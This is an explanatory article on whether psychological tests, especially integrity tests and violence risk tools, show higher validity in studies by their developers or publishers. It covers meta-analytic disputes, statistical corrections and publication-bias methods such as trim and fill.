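# Do Tests Look Better in Their Developers' Own Studies? Sponsorship and Allegiance Effects in Validation Research

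## What is a validation study, and why does it matter who runs it?

A validation study examines how well scores on a test match or predict the behaviour it is meant to indicate. Employers give job applicants integrity tests, questionnaires meant to identify people likely to steal or break rules at work. Psychiatrists, prison psychologists and parole boards use violence risk tools, which turn facts about a person's history and state of mind into a score or a risk category. Someone has to show that the scores are related to what people later do, and for a new test that is usually its developer.

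Researchers in several fields have noticed that published results tend to favour whatever the researcher has a stake in. For tests, a sponsorship effect means higher reported validity in studies that the test's seller paid for or carried out. An authorship effect means higher reported validity in studies written or co-written by one of the test's authors. "Allegiance effect" is the general term, and it also covers results that favour what a researcher believes. The psychologists Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, call the term "something of a misnomer" because it implies a bias when the cause is unknown. A test's authors might, for example, get better results because they know how to use it. Lilienfeld and Jones suggest "investigator effect" as a neutral name but don't insist on it. The older name is still used, and it is best read as a label for the pattern,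 whatever the cause.

### From candidate questions to a working test

The Classification of Violence Risk, software that estimates how likely a psychiatric patient is to become violent after discharge, went through the usual stages. It grew out of the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, whose researchers assessed more than 1,000 patients in acute psychiatric hospitals and followed them for 20 weeks. The team started with more than 100 candidate risk factors, just as questionnaire developers would start by writing many more items than they need. The development sample is the group of people whose data developers use to decide which items or factors to keep.

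The team then built a classification tree, a chain of questions in which each answer determines the next question and every path ends in a risk group. A factor near the top of such a tree carries more weight than one further down. *The Classification of Violence Risk* explains that the team therefore built several trees, each starting from a different factor, and combined the estimates.

Monahan, Steadman and colleagues report in *An actuarial model of violence risk assessment for persons with mental disorders* that the model predicted violence with considerable accuracy in the development sample. High accuracy is expected in the sample used to build a model, because some predictors may be selected by chance. If all 100 candidate factors were worthless, about five would still appear to be associated with violence at the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a procedure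 that keeps the best predictors would keep those five. Chance associations don't carry over to other patients, so accuracy drops when the model is applied to new patients, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. A figure from the development sample is therefore weak evidence of how well a test will perform in use. Monahan and colleagues went on to test the model on new patients in a study published in 2005.

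Henry Steadman is the first author of the 2000 paper on the tree method and the second author of that check. This makes the check a developer study, which is a study that an instrument's authors, translators or publisher ran or paid for. An independent study comes from people who had no part in making, translating or selling the instrument.

Developers have legitimate reasons to run the first studies of their own tests. When a test is new, nobody else has the scoring key or trained raters, and outsiders have little reason to spend years following people up to evaluate an instrument that may not work. Buyers also want figures before they buy. Developers in other fields study their own products too. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, a review of new parenting programmes, found that the developer often served as both trainer and researcher. The review describes this as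 partly a strength, since it helps to ensure that trainers deliver the programme as described, and predicts that developers will matter less as the programmes spread. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, gives the commercial examples of carmakers running fuel-economy tests on their own vehicles and sunscreen manufacturers paying laboratories to test their products.

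After running the first study, a test's author or publisher also keeps the item-by-item answers, the follow-up records and often the scoring key. An outsider who wants to rerun the analysis needs their cooperation. Without it, the outsider has to collect a new sample or accept the published figure.

### The measures

Every validation study needs a criterion, the outcome against which the researchers check the test. This might be a supervisor's rating or a record of theft for an integrity test, or a new conviction for a violence risk tool. Most theft goes undetected and plenty of violence never reaches a court, so a test can look poor because the criterion misses behavior that the test correctly predicted.

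The validity coefficient, written r, is the correlation between test scores and the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. An r of .20 means that people who score one standard deviation above average on the test score, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation above average on the criterion. If a firm splits its staff into top and bottom halves on both the test and the criterion, and the correlation between the two splits is .20, then 60 of every 100 high scorers on the test are in the top half on the criterion, compared with 40 of every 100 low scorers.

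Many published figures are corrected validities: coefficients that the researchers have raised by formula. One common correction allows for an unreliable criterion. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and random disagreement of that sort pulls the observed correlation down. The formula divides the observed coefficient by the square root of the criterion's reliability:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the criterion)

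Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, put the average agreement between supervisors on overall job performance at .52. Correcting a test's observed correlation for this unreliability means dividing it by √.52, so .20 becomes about .28. At that reliability, the correction raises every coefficient by the same 39%, however good or bad the test. The corrected figure estimates how well the test would predict a worker's performance if ratings contained no error. A theorist may reasonably want that estimate, but an employer who continues to use ordinary supervisors' ratings will still see a correlation of .20.

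The .52 is disputed. LeBreton, Scherer and James argued in 2014 that it appears too low, which would make the usual corrections too generous. Shen (2014) replied that the estimate, which rests on 40 samples and 14,650 people, is an empirical finding that anyone can test. If the reliability were .80 instead, the same .20 would rise only to .22.

The other common correction is for range restriction. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hired, and if it hired on the test, their scores bunch together near the top. A narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Write u for the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The standard formula for direct selection on the test is:

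corrected r = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

If the standard deviation of test scores is 15 among applicants and 10 among hired workers, the ratio u is 1.5, and correcting for range restriction raises an r of .20 to about .29. A researcher who first corrects for the unreliable criterion gets about .40 from the same data, twice the observed correlation.

Both corrections are legitimate, but each depends on a number that often comes from other studies. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), sets out a 2022 argument by Sackett and colleagues that common ways of borrowing these numbers inflate validities. They mainly criticize using range restriction estimates from predictive studies, which test applicants and later see how they perform, to correct concurrent studies, which test people already in the job.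 Anyone comparing a publisher's figure with an outsider's first needs to know whether both are observed or both are corrected.

Research on violence risk mostly uses other measures, such as the area under the curve (AUC), because the outcome is a yes or a no. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who offended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. If three people who offended scored 8, 6 and 3, and four who did not scored 7, 4, 2 and 1, there are twelve ways to pair someone from the first group with someone from the second. The person who offended has the higher score in nine of those pairs, so the AUC is 9/12, or .75. A test that did no better than chance would have an AUC of .5. In the check on new patients, the MacArthur model had an AUC of .63 or .70, depending on the outcome measure.

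The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) depends on a cut-off, the score above which a result counts as positive. Suppose 50 of 200 released prisoners reoffend, and the tool had flagged 35 of those 50 and 60 of the other 150. The odds of having been flagged are 35 to 15 (2.33) among those who reoffended and 60 to 90 (0.67) among those who did not. Dividing the first by the second gives a DOR of 3.5, where 1 would mean the tool did no better than chance. In this example, 37% of flagged people reoffend, against 14% of the rest, so flagged people reoffend about 2.6 times as often, not 3.5 times. Moving the cut-off, for instance by counting a "moderate risk" group as positive instead of negative, can change the DOR but not the AUC, which is calculated from the whole ranking.

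### Money, authorship and belief

A researcher can be tied to a test in three ways, and the literature often conflates them. The test's seller may have paid for the study. The researcher may have written the test. Or the researcher may believe in the test, having trained on it, taught it or defended it in print for years.

Financial interest, authorship and belief in a test often coincide, but they need not. A consultant can take a publisher's fee to study a test that she did not write and has no feelings about. An academic can write a risk tool, give it away and earn nothing from it, but still care a great deal whether it works. A clinician who neither wrote the test nor earns money from it may believe in it most strongly. Translators are hard to classify. They usually work with the developers' permission and become something like the owners of the tool in their own country, so a reviewer's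 comparison will depend on whether they are counted as developers or outsiders.

A test's developer can earn money by selling manuals and scoring sheets, running training sessions and testifying as an expert witness. Good results also help attract research grants, and they can bring recognition in the field and promotion even to authors who take no royalties. A declaration of interests that covers only payments would miss most of these authors.

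Reviewers have defined sponsorship in different ways, even though payment looks like the easiest tie to code. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer funded the trial, an author was affiliated with the company, the data came from the company's website, or the paper named the company in its acknowledgements or statement of interests. Other reviewers of drug research don't define industry funding.

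A researcher's belief in a test is even harder to establish. In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) rated psychotherapy researchers' allegiances in three ways: from their published papers, by asking colleagues who knew them well, and by asking the researchers themselves. The colleagues' ratings and the self-ratings agreed only moderately. Lilienfeld and Jones therefore advise anyone reviewing a body of validation studies to measure allegiance by more than one method. Authorship is easier to check because it only requires comparing the names on the test and the study. That probably helps explain why studies of risk tools have relied on it, although it misses committed users of a test who had no part in writing it.

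### Drug trials and psychotherapy

The question came to testing from medicine. Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, reviewed 30 studies that compared company-funded drug research with research funded by others. The odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in the company-funded work (odds ratio 4.05). None of the 13 studies that looked at methods found that company-funded research was of poorer quality.

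Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, later covered drugs and medical devices together in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The 2017 edition, by Lundh and colleagues, included 75 papers and found that industry-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies. The difference between this figure and the earlier 4.05 is smaller than it looks, because 4.05 is a ratio of odds and 1.27 is a ratio of frequencies. If half of all independent studies favoured the product, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 80% of sponsored studies did, and a frequency ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% did. The gap is still substantial, but the reviews covered different sets of studies and counted different outcomes.

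Neither review rules out the possibility that companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think are better, or may pick weak competitors to test them against. To address this, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drug against the same alternatives but had different funders. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials she studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker or marketer had sponsored the trial. The same problem arises when comparing tests. If developers studied one test and independent researchers studied another, a difference in results could come from the tests or from who ran the studies.

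Psychotherapy trials often compare schools of treatment, and the investigator frequently belongs to one of them. Company money is seldom at stake. Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 such comparisons and found that their three ratings of allegiance together explained 69% of the variance in how the treatments fared against each other. Such a large figure from so few comparisons is suspect, and later work has found a much smaller one. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found a mean correlation of .262 between allegiance and outcome, or about 7% of the variance. They also found that the size of the association varied with the reviewers' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance biases research.

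Research on allegiance effects came to psychological tests late. In 2008, Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini found that studies by the developers of three risk tools for offenders reported higher validity than studies by outsiders. In their commentary, Lilienfeld and Jones called this the "first reasonably clear evidence" of allegiance effects in psychological assessment.

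## Do integrity tests look better when their publishers do the research?

Integrity tests come in two forms. In an overt test, applicants answer direct questions about dishonesty, including how common they think theft is, what should happen to a worker who steals and, in some tests, what they have stolen themselves. In a personality-based test, they answer questions about traits such as dependability and sociability, and can't easily tell what the test is for. Its developers intend the score to predict a wide range of trouble at work, including theft, absence, lateness, drug use and violence. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, suspected that both forms mostly measure conscientiousness.

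The companies that sold the tests did much of the early research on them. They had a developer's usual reasons for going first, and they had clients with staff to test, but none of this gave them much reason to write a journal article. Ones and colleagues complained that only a small proportion of the validation studies had reached the journals, and that many of the unpublished reports were sketchy and left out important information. They knew of three earlier meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many studies), each covering a single test. The Stanton Corporation issued the one on its own Stanton Survey.

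### An estimate from the publishers' files

Ones and colleagues had no ties to any integrity test publisher. The US Navy paid for some of their research, and they say they began it sceptical of the tests. But much of their data came from publishers. An earlier review had found 43 integrity tests in use in the United States. The team telephoned or wrote to the publishers and authors of each one, and to the publishers of tests the review had missed. Some sent technical reports, and some sent computer printouts that nobody had written up. Only 247 of the 665 validity coefficients they gathered came from published studies or reviews. The team calculated 126 itself from data that publishers or authors had supplied.

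The final version appeared in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, with 665 coefficients across 576,460 data points. Its best-known result is a corrected validity of .41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. That figure comes from only 23 of the 665 coefficients, based on 6,674 job applicants who took the test before they were rated. The mean observed correlation was .25. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .35, and also correcting for range restriction raised it to .41.

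Ones and colleagues had a good reason to prefer this subset, since it comes closest to the way employers use the tests, but the choice also raised the figure. The corrected mean was .34 across all 222 coefficients for job performance, and .26 for supervisors' ratings in predictive studies of current employees. The largest predictive study of supervisors' ratings found an observed correlation of .15. It can't be among the 23, because it had 6,884 people, more than all of them combined.

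The team examined seven features of studies that might be related to validity, such as the type of test and the complexity of the job, but not whether a test publisher had run the study. The closest they came was comparing published with unpublished results, and the correlation between publication and validity was negligible (−.02). This is some reassurance that journals were not favoring studies with higher validity. It is little evidence about sponsorship, since a test publisher's staff can write for journals and academics can leave studies unpublished.

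Publishers also helped with the coding. When the team's coders disagreed about a study, usually because the report was vague, they asked the test's publisher, and this settled 64 of the 73 disagreements. Probably nobody else could have answered, but a team that relies on a test's sellers for both data and explanations cannot tell what they leave out. The team lists 25 tests that contributed data, far fewer than the number whose publishers it approached. Some of the missing tests may never have had a validation study, and publishers may have withheld studies of others.

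### Publishers' studies and everyone else's

In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) compared publishers' studies with those by other researchers, which the earlier team had not done. They were responding to complaints that this research used weak methods and relied heavily on unpublished data from publishers. They pooled 104 studies with 134 independent samples, and roughly half of the studies were by publishers.

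To be included, a study had to meet professional standards for validating tests, report results for a scale that specifically measured integrity, and relate those scores to individuals' behaviour at work. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the team required details of each study's design and analysis, which ruled out results known only from earlier reviews. About half of the included studies had also been in the 1993 collection.

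The overall estimates were low, except for counterproductive behaviour, the field's term for theft, absenteeism, rule-breaking and similar conduct:

| Criterion | Observed validity | Corrected for an unreliable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .12 | .15 |
| Performance in training | .13 | .16 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | .26 | .32 |
| Staff turnover | .07 | .09 |

Few studies reported enough to correct for range restriction. An illustrative correction raised the figure for job performance from .15 to .18.

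For job performance, the corrected validity was .27 in studies by publishers and .12 in studies by others. The two figures are comparable because both are corrected only for unreliability in the criterion. If supervisors' ratings contained no error, a validity of .27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 high scorers on the test were in the top half for job performance, and .12 would mean that about 56 were, compared with 50 by chance.

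The overall mean of .15 gives a rough idea of how much evidence supports each figure. If every study belonged to one group or the other and the team weighted studies by sample size, as meta-analysts usually do, then publishers' studies supplied about a fifth of the people, because .15 is a fifth of the way from .12 to .27. Rounding in the published figures means the share could be anywhere from an eighth to a little over a quarter. This suggests that .27 is the less certain figure, although it doesn't reveal how many samples were in each group.

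In their abstract, Van Iddekinge and colleagues compare publishers' results with other researchers' for job performance only. Most buyers want fewer thefts, so they care more about whether the gap extends to counterproductive behaviour. But a simple comparison would be hard to interpret there, because the results depend so much on how researchers find out who has misbehaved.

### How researchers measure misconduct

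Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected validity of .42 for counterproductive behaviour when test-takers reported on themselves, .15 when the data came from employee records, and .11 when other people reported on them. The overall figure of .32 averages these results, and by the same arithmetic as before, self-reports must have had roughly two-thirds of the weight.

Ones and colleagues had found the same pattern twenty years earlier, with a corrected validity of .58 against admissions and .32 against external measures such as records and supervisors' reports. At the extremes, the corrected correlation between overt tests and admissions of general misconduct was .99 among people already in a job, but it was .13 when researchers tested applicants and later checked which of them the employer had caught stealing. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting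 Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, likewise found correlations of .34 to .51 with admitted abuse among students and employees, and every study they located had given the test and measured the abuse at about the same time.

A correlation of .99 is too high to reflect prediction. Some overt tests include questions about past thefts, and for several others the researchers used a separate list of admissions as the criterion. Candid people will admit to more than guarded people on both questionnaires, so the scores correlate whether or not the test predicts anything. All of the studies that used admissions were also concurrent, so they related test scores to past behavior.

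Records have the opposite fault, because they miss most thefts, so Ones and colleagues declined to treat them as the better measure. They pointed to research on juvenile delinquency in which admissions correlated at about .50 with actual behaviour. They also checked whether poor records could explain the estimate of .13 for theft. Their correction had assumed a reliability of .69, but even a reliability of .30 would have raised the estimate only to .20.

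Publishers and outsiders can find different average validities without any bias if they use different criteria. Suppose a test has a validity of .42 against self-reports and .15 against records, whoever runs the study. If publishers use self-reports in 80% of their studies and outsiders in 20% of theirs, the publishers' average will be .37 and the outsiders' .20.

The choice of criterion can also hide a gap between publishers and outsiders. Suppose that publishers' results are too high by .10 on both criteria, but that publishers use self-reports in only 20% of their studies because their clients have personnel files. Outsiders, who often have no access to such files, use self-reports in 80%. The publishers' average is then .30 and the outsiders' is .37, and anyone comparing the averages would conclude that publishers were more cautious. A fair test of sponsorship effects for counterproductive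 behaviour has to compare publishers and outsiders within each type of criterion.

This problem is smaller for job performance, where the criterion is nearly always a supervisor's rating. Self-reports can't explain much of the difference between .27 and .12, although other differences between the studies could still explain some of it.

### The exchange of 2012

The *Journal of Applied Psychology* printed the new meta-analysis together with two critical comments, a reply and an outside assessment. In the comment from the industry, *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) accepted that the results confirmed a meaningful link between integrity tests and counterproductive behaviour, but objected to the implication that publishers produce biased research. At least some of the six signatories had a history with the tests. They included William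 G. Harris and David W. Arnold. A W. G. Harris had written the meta-analysis issued by the Stanton Corporation, and a D. W. Arnold had written a research memorandum for the publisher of another integrity test, the Reid Report.

The other comment, *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, came from Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), who also wrote the 1993 meta-analysis. They judged the new conclusions neither accurate nor reliable. They had no stake in selling tests, but they had a much-cited estimate to defend.

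**Which studies should count.** Harris and colleagues complained that the new analysis left out four kinds of evidence: laboratory studies, comparisons of contrasting groups (such as offenders and other people), studies of whole workplaces, and studies that track losses over time. If a shop's losses fall after it starts testing applicants, the cause may be something else, such as new cameras. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that they had asked how well the tests predict an individual's behaviour at work, and had set their inclusion rules to fit that question. They also analysed some of the excluded types of study and found suspiciously high figures, with corrected validities of up to .80 where the criterion was a lie-detector result.

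The 1992 report supports the newer team on this point. In it, Ones and colleagues wrote that lie-detector results, drops in a company's losses, and comparisons of criminals with other people do not on their own make a convincing case that a test works in hiring. They regarded such findings as evidence about what the tests measure.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues then applied their inclusion rules to the studies they could obtain from the 1993 collection, and only about 30% passed. This raises serious concerns about the evidence behind the .41, but the finding has two limits. The studies that outsiders can obtain may differ from the ones they can't, and a study can fail a rule because its report lacks detail, even if its result is correct.

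Ones and colleagues examined the other team's coded data and reported that it often included scales that were not integrity tests. If so, the new estimates understate the validity of integrity tests. The mistake could also have created part of the gap between publishers' and outsiders' results. Publishers study their own commercial tests, while academics may be more likely to use general personality scales, which would lower the outsiders' average if misclassified as integrity tests.

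Both sets of critics disputed the statistical corrections. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied that the alternatives would make little or no difference, and a calculation supports this. Their mean observed correlation in predictive studies of applicants was .11. Correcting it with the reliability and range restriction figures that Ones and colleagues used to get .41 gives about .19. The two teams disagree because they started from different observed correlations.

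**What the publisher gap means.** Ones and colleagues argued that a difference between publishers' results and other researchers' results can't establish bias, because other explanations are "possible, even likely". They also faulted the new analysis for not being fully hierarchical. A fully hierarchical analysis splits the studies by one feature, then splits each group by the next, so that every comparison holds the other features constant. In their own 1992 results for predictive studies of supervisors' ratings, the corrected validity was .41 for applicants and .26 for employees, a difference of .15, which is as large as the publisher gap. If publishers had mostly tested applicants and other researchers had mostly tested employees, study design could account for the whole gap.

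Nobody in the exchange established that publishers and outsiders did differ in this way. A full hierarchical analysis also needs a lot of data. When Ones and colleagues ran one for counterproductive behaviour, they lost about a third of their data because of missing details, and they worried about how few studies remained in some groups. Van Iddekinge and colleagues had 134 samples spread over several criteria, so they would have run out of data sooner. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because the split shows a pattern related to sponsorship but doesn't establish its cause.

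Ones and colleagues called the new database partial. Harris and colleagues raised the publishers' provision of studies as a separate issue. Van Iddekinge and colleagues responded by describing their attempts to get studies and other information from both groups. In 1992 Ones and colleagues had offered a list of the relevant studies to anyone who asked, but the list didn't give researchers access to studies in publishers' files. A critic who controls or has seen the missing studies can always say that an outsider's sample is incomplete, and the outsider can't check that claim.

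### Two sets of studies that should agree

The journal asked for no winner, but Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to work out why the two meta-analyses differed. They narrowed the comparison to predictive studies of applicants that did not rely on self-reports. Sackett and colleagues later gave the figures for job performance, using a slightly different range restriction correction that moves the older estimate from .41 to .44:

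| Predictive studies of applicants | 1993 meta-analysis | 2012 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 23 | 24 |
| People | about 7,000 | about 7,000 |
| Mean observed correlation | .25 | .11 |
| Corrected for unreliable ratings | .35 | .15 |
| Also corrected for range restriction | .44 | .18 |

The two sets of studies are of the same kind, with nearly the same number of studies and about the same number of people. Sackett and Schmitt thought the difference was unlikely to come from the rules for including studies, the statistical corrections, or second-order sampling error, which is luck in which studies happen to be available. The 23 correlations in the 1992 report had a standard deviation of about .075, so luck of this kind would give their mean a standard error of about .016, compared with the difference of .14.

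The overlap between the two collections makes the difference harder to explain. If half of the applicant studies in each set were shared, as was roughly true of the 2012 collection as a whole, and both teams recorded the same value for each shared study, then the remaining studies would have to differ by .28 on average. Sackett and Schmitt concluded that the source of the disagreement was impossible to determine because neither team had documented every correlation it used in enough detail.

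The 1993 estimate for all 222 job performance coefficients was .34, after correction for both unreliable ratings and range restriction. Without the range restriction correction, it was about .28, close to the .27 for publishers' studies in the 2012 data, which also lacked that correction. This is what one would expect if the older collection consisted largely of publishers' work, and in that case the two teams roughly agree about what publishers' studies report. The match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't explain why publishers' results are higher. It does suggest that the low results from outsiders were the main addition in the 2012 analysis.

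### The estimate since then

In their 2021 review of selection methods, Sackett and colleagues argued that psychologists had been correcting too much for range restriction, and they lowered many validity estimates by between .10 and .20. They did not lower the 1993 estimate for integrity tests, because Ones and colleagues had taken their range data from predictive studies and applied them to predictive studies. They raised it to .44, reasoning that employers had probably not hired on the integrity test alone.

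Sackett and colleagues had no explanation for the difference between the two meta-analyses' estimates, .44 and .18, so they averaged them, weighted by sample size, and got .31. The fall from .41 to .31 therefore comes entirely from including the 2012 results. The new estimate doesn't separate publishers' studies from others, and people trying to reconcile the findings still can't get the unpublished data that publishers gave to the 1993 team.

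A validity of .31 ranks integrity tests level with cognitive ability tests in the review. But that average should reassure few employers. Integrity tests would be the best predictor of job performance on the list if their validity were .44, just ahead of structured interviews at .42, but would fall slightly below unstructured interviews if it were .18. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of the true validity across settings is .20, one of the largest in their table, and part of that spread comes from the disagreement between the two sources. On their figures, about one setting in ten would have a validity below .05.

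## What do test vendors leave out of their manuals?

A test's technical manual presents the publisher's evidence that the test works. Manuals often contain studies that no journal published, and meta-analysts collect these studies to guard against publication bias, a systematic difference between the results people can find and all the results researchers obtained. This only helps if the manuals are complete. Ones and colleagues found that published and unpublished validities were about equally high, but this would also happen if test publishers and journals both left out low results.

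In *Publication Bias: A Case Study of Four Test Vendors*, McDaniel, Rothstein and Whetzel (2006) looked for gaps in publishers' own validity data. They examined 18 scales (sets of questions that each give one score) from four publishers, identified only as vendors A to D.

### How to look for missing studies

An analyst usually starts with a funnel plot, a graph with one dot for each study. The dot's horizontal position shows the correlation the study found, and its height shows the study's precision, which depends mainly on sample size. If a scale's true validity is .20, about two-thirds of studies with 50 people will find a correlation between .06 and .34, and about two-thirds of studies with 400 people will find one between .15 and .25. A complete set of studies therefore forms a roughly symmetrical funnel, wide at the bottom and narrow at the top.

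A small study reaches statistical significance only if its correlation is large. So a publisher that drops non-significant results will mostly drop small studies with low correlations. This leaves a gap in the bottom left of the funnel plot and makes the average correlation of the remaining studies too high.

It's hard to judge symmetry by eye, especially with only a dozen dots. Duval and Tweedie (2000), in *Trim and Fill*, turned the judgement into a calculation. Suppose a manual reports eight studies of a scale, each with 100 workers, and the correlations are .12, .14, .16, .20, .22, .36, .42 and .46. Their mean is .26. The method then works like this:

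1. Rank the studies by their distance from the mean, in either direction. The two furthest away, .46 and .42, are both above the mean, and the next, .12, is below it. A long run of high results at the far end suggests that the matching low results are missing. One of Duval and Tweedie's formulas takes the length of this run and subtracts one, which gives an estimate of one missing study.
2. Trim that many studies from the high end. Without .46, the mean is .23.
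3. Rank all eight studies again by their distance from the new mean. The three furthest away are now .46, .42 and .36, so the estimate rises to two missing studies. Without .46 and .42, the mean is .20. Ranking the studies around .20 gives two missing studies again, so the trimming stops.
4. Put the trimmed studies back and fill in an imaginary partner for each one, equally far below .20. The partners have correlations of −.02 and −.06. The mean of all ten studies is .20, and this is the corrected estimate.

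With real data, larger studies get more weight in each of these means. Duval and Tweedie tried the method on 19 studies of whether teachers' expectations affect pupils' IQ scores. The results suggested that two to six studies were missing, and filling in three reduced the average effect considerably.

The result can depend on the formula. Duval and Tweedie give three formulas for estimating the number of missing studies. One of them uses the whole ranking rather than only the run at the end. For the eight studies above, it estimates that none are missing, which would leave the mean at .26. Duval and Tweedie advise analysts to try all three formulas and treat any disagreement as a range of possible answers.

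### What two of the vendors left out

McDaniel and colleagues found little or no sign of missing results for vendors A and C. For vendors B and D, trim and fill reduced the validity of three scales by a third or more:

| Scale | Mean validity as reported | After trim and fill | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | .33 | .20 | 39% |
| B2 | .36 | .24 | 33% |
| D2 | .24 | .16 | 33% |

The difference would matter to a buyer. At .33, about two in three high scorers on the test would be in the top half on the criterion, compared with three in five at .20.

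A funnel plot can be asymmetrical even if nobody withheld results, because small studies may really find higher validity. For instance, a publisher working with one small employer can match the scale to the job and persuade supervisors to rate carefully, while a large study covers many jobs and many careless raters. But vendor B confirmed that it reported only correlations that were significant and in the desired direction, and vendor D stated in its manual that it had followed the same rule for most of its studies. These statements are the most valuable evidence in the paper because they establish selective reporting without relying on any assumption about funnel plots.

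Vendor D disclosed its rule in its manual, so this wasn't a secret. The people who wrote the manuals may have thought they were leaving out clutter, since a non-significant result is easily taken to mean that a study found nothing. But a correlation of .15 among 60 workers is an imprecise estimate, not evidence that a test fails, and a meta-analyst can average it with others to get a precise one. Readers who know the rule still can't correct for it unless the manual also gives the number of results the vendor left out.

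Because the rule requires results to be "in the desired direction," a publisher following it would also drop a significant result in the opposite direction, such as a finding that high scorers on a scale were worse workers.

### Why failsafe N missed the problem

Before trim and fill, the usual check was failsafe N, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979. It estimates how many hidden studies with an average result of zero it would take to make the combined evidence non-significant. If the number is large, the analyst concludes that missing studies aren't a serious threat. The usual formula is:

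failsafe N = (sum of the studies' z-scores)² / 2.706 − number of studies

A z-score is the study's result divided by its standard error. The figure 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the z-score needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Rosenthal suggested that a result was safe if failsafe N was more than ten above five times the number of studies. For the eight studies in the example, the threshold is 50 and failsafe N is about 160, so the scale passes easily, although trim and fill would reduce its estimated validity from .26 to .20.

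McDaniel and colleagues found that nearly all of the 18 scales passed this check, because failsafe N addresses only whether the evidence for any relationship at all could disappear. Few people doubted that the scales had some validity, but buyers needed to know how much, and scales with true validities of .20 and .33 can both pass. The formula also assumes that the hidden studies average exactly zero. If a test is worthless and its publisher reports only the significant results in the desired direction, the hidden results will average slightly below zero, and fewer of them would be enough to overturn the conclusion.

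### How far to trust the corrected figures

The clean results for vendors A and C are less reassuring because few studies were available for each scale. In Duval and Tweedie's simulations, when 15 studies were available and 10 were missing, the three formulas detected an average of 4.6, 6.4 and 8.6 of the missing studies. Their tests for publication bias become fairly powerful only when more than five or six studies are missing, so a vendor could leave out two or three results for a scale without anyone being able to detect it with confidence.

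The formulas can also produce false alarms. With 25 studies available and none missing, they estimated between 0.5 and 1.3 missing studies on average. Duval and Tweedie warn against inferring publication bias from such small estimates. An analyst who checks 18 scales will probably find some that look suspicious by chance. The asymmetry in the scales of vendors B and D would therefore be much weaker evidence without the vendors' own statements.

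In *Trim-and-Fill is Full of It (bias)*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2014) argue that trim and fill's more serious fault is that it corrects too little. They simulated large meta-analyses of studies with samples of 10 to 70, in which only significant results were visible. Trim and fill left the estimates far too high, especially when the true effect was small or zero. This is partly because the method assumes the lowest results are missing, whereas journals and publishers usually select results for significance. Duval and Tweedie had argued that both kinds of selection would remove the same studies except when a study was large. But Uri and colleagues found that the method did badly even when its assumption held, and that it seemed to work well only when few studies were missing.

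Uri and colleagues have a stake in this, since they developed p-curve, a rival method, and the post says that p-curve "nails it" in the same simulations. But they published their code, so a sceptic can rerun the simulations.

Vendor B confirmed that it reported only significant results, which is the situation these simulations represent. The corrected figures of .20 and .24 are probably still too high if that rule explains all the asymmetry in its scales, but they could be too low if small studies found higher validity for some other reason. Vendor B's confirmation makes an overestimate more likely, though only the missing results could show which is true.

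The studies were also concurrent, so an employer choosing between applicants might see validities different from even the corrected figures.

McDaniel and colleagues had no independent studies of the same scales to compare with the vendors' results, so they didn't measure a sponsorship effect. An academic who didn't publish non-significant results would produce the same kind of funnel plot. Their findings do show that selective reporting by a publisher can be large enough to matter. If the .27 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found in publishers' studies of integrity tests fell by as much as scales B1, B2 and D2 did, it would be between .16 and .18, which would close most of the gap with other researchers' .12. This gives only a rough idea of the effect's size, because nobody knows whether those publishers followed vendor B's rule.

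### Selection models and later evidence

Selection models deal with significance more directly. The analyst assumes that significant results are more likely to be reported than non-significant ones, then estimates the average validity that would best explain the reported results. In a crude version, suppose a manual lists eight significant correlations averaging .30 and four non-significant ones averaging .10. The simple mean is .23. If the publisher reported non-significant results half as often as significant ones, the four non-significant correlations represent eight that were found, and the mean falls to .20.

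A full selection model estimates the reporting rates and the average validity together, which takes more studies than most manuals contain. With few studies, an analyst can assume several reporting rates and see how much the average validity changes. Vendor B's confirmation would simplify the analysis by fixing the reporting rate for non-significant results at zero. The analyst would then estimate validity from the pattern of the significant results alone, which is also the idea behind p-curve.

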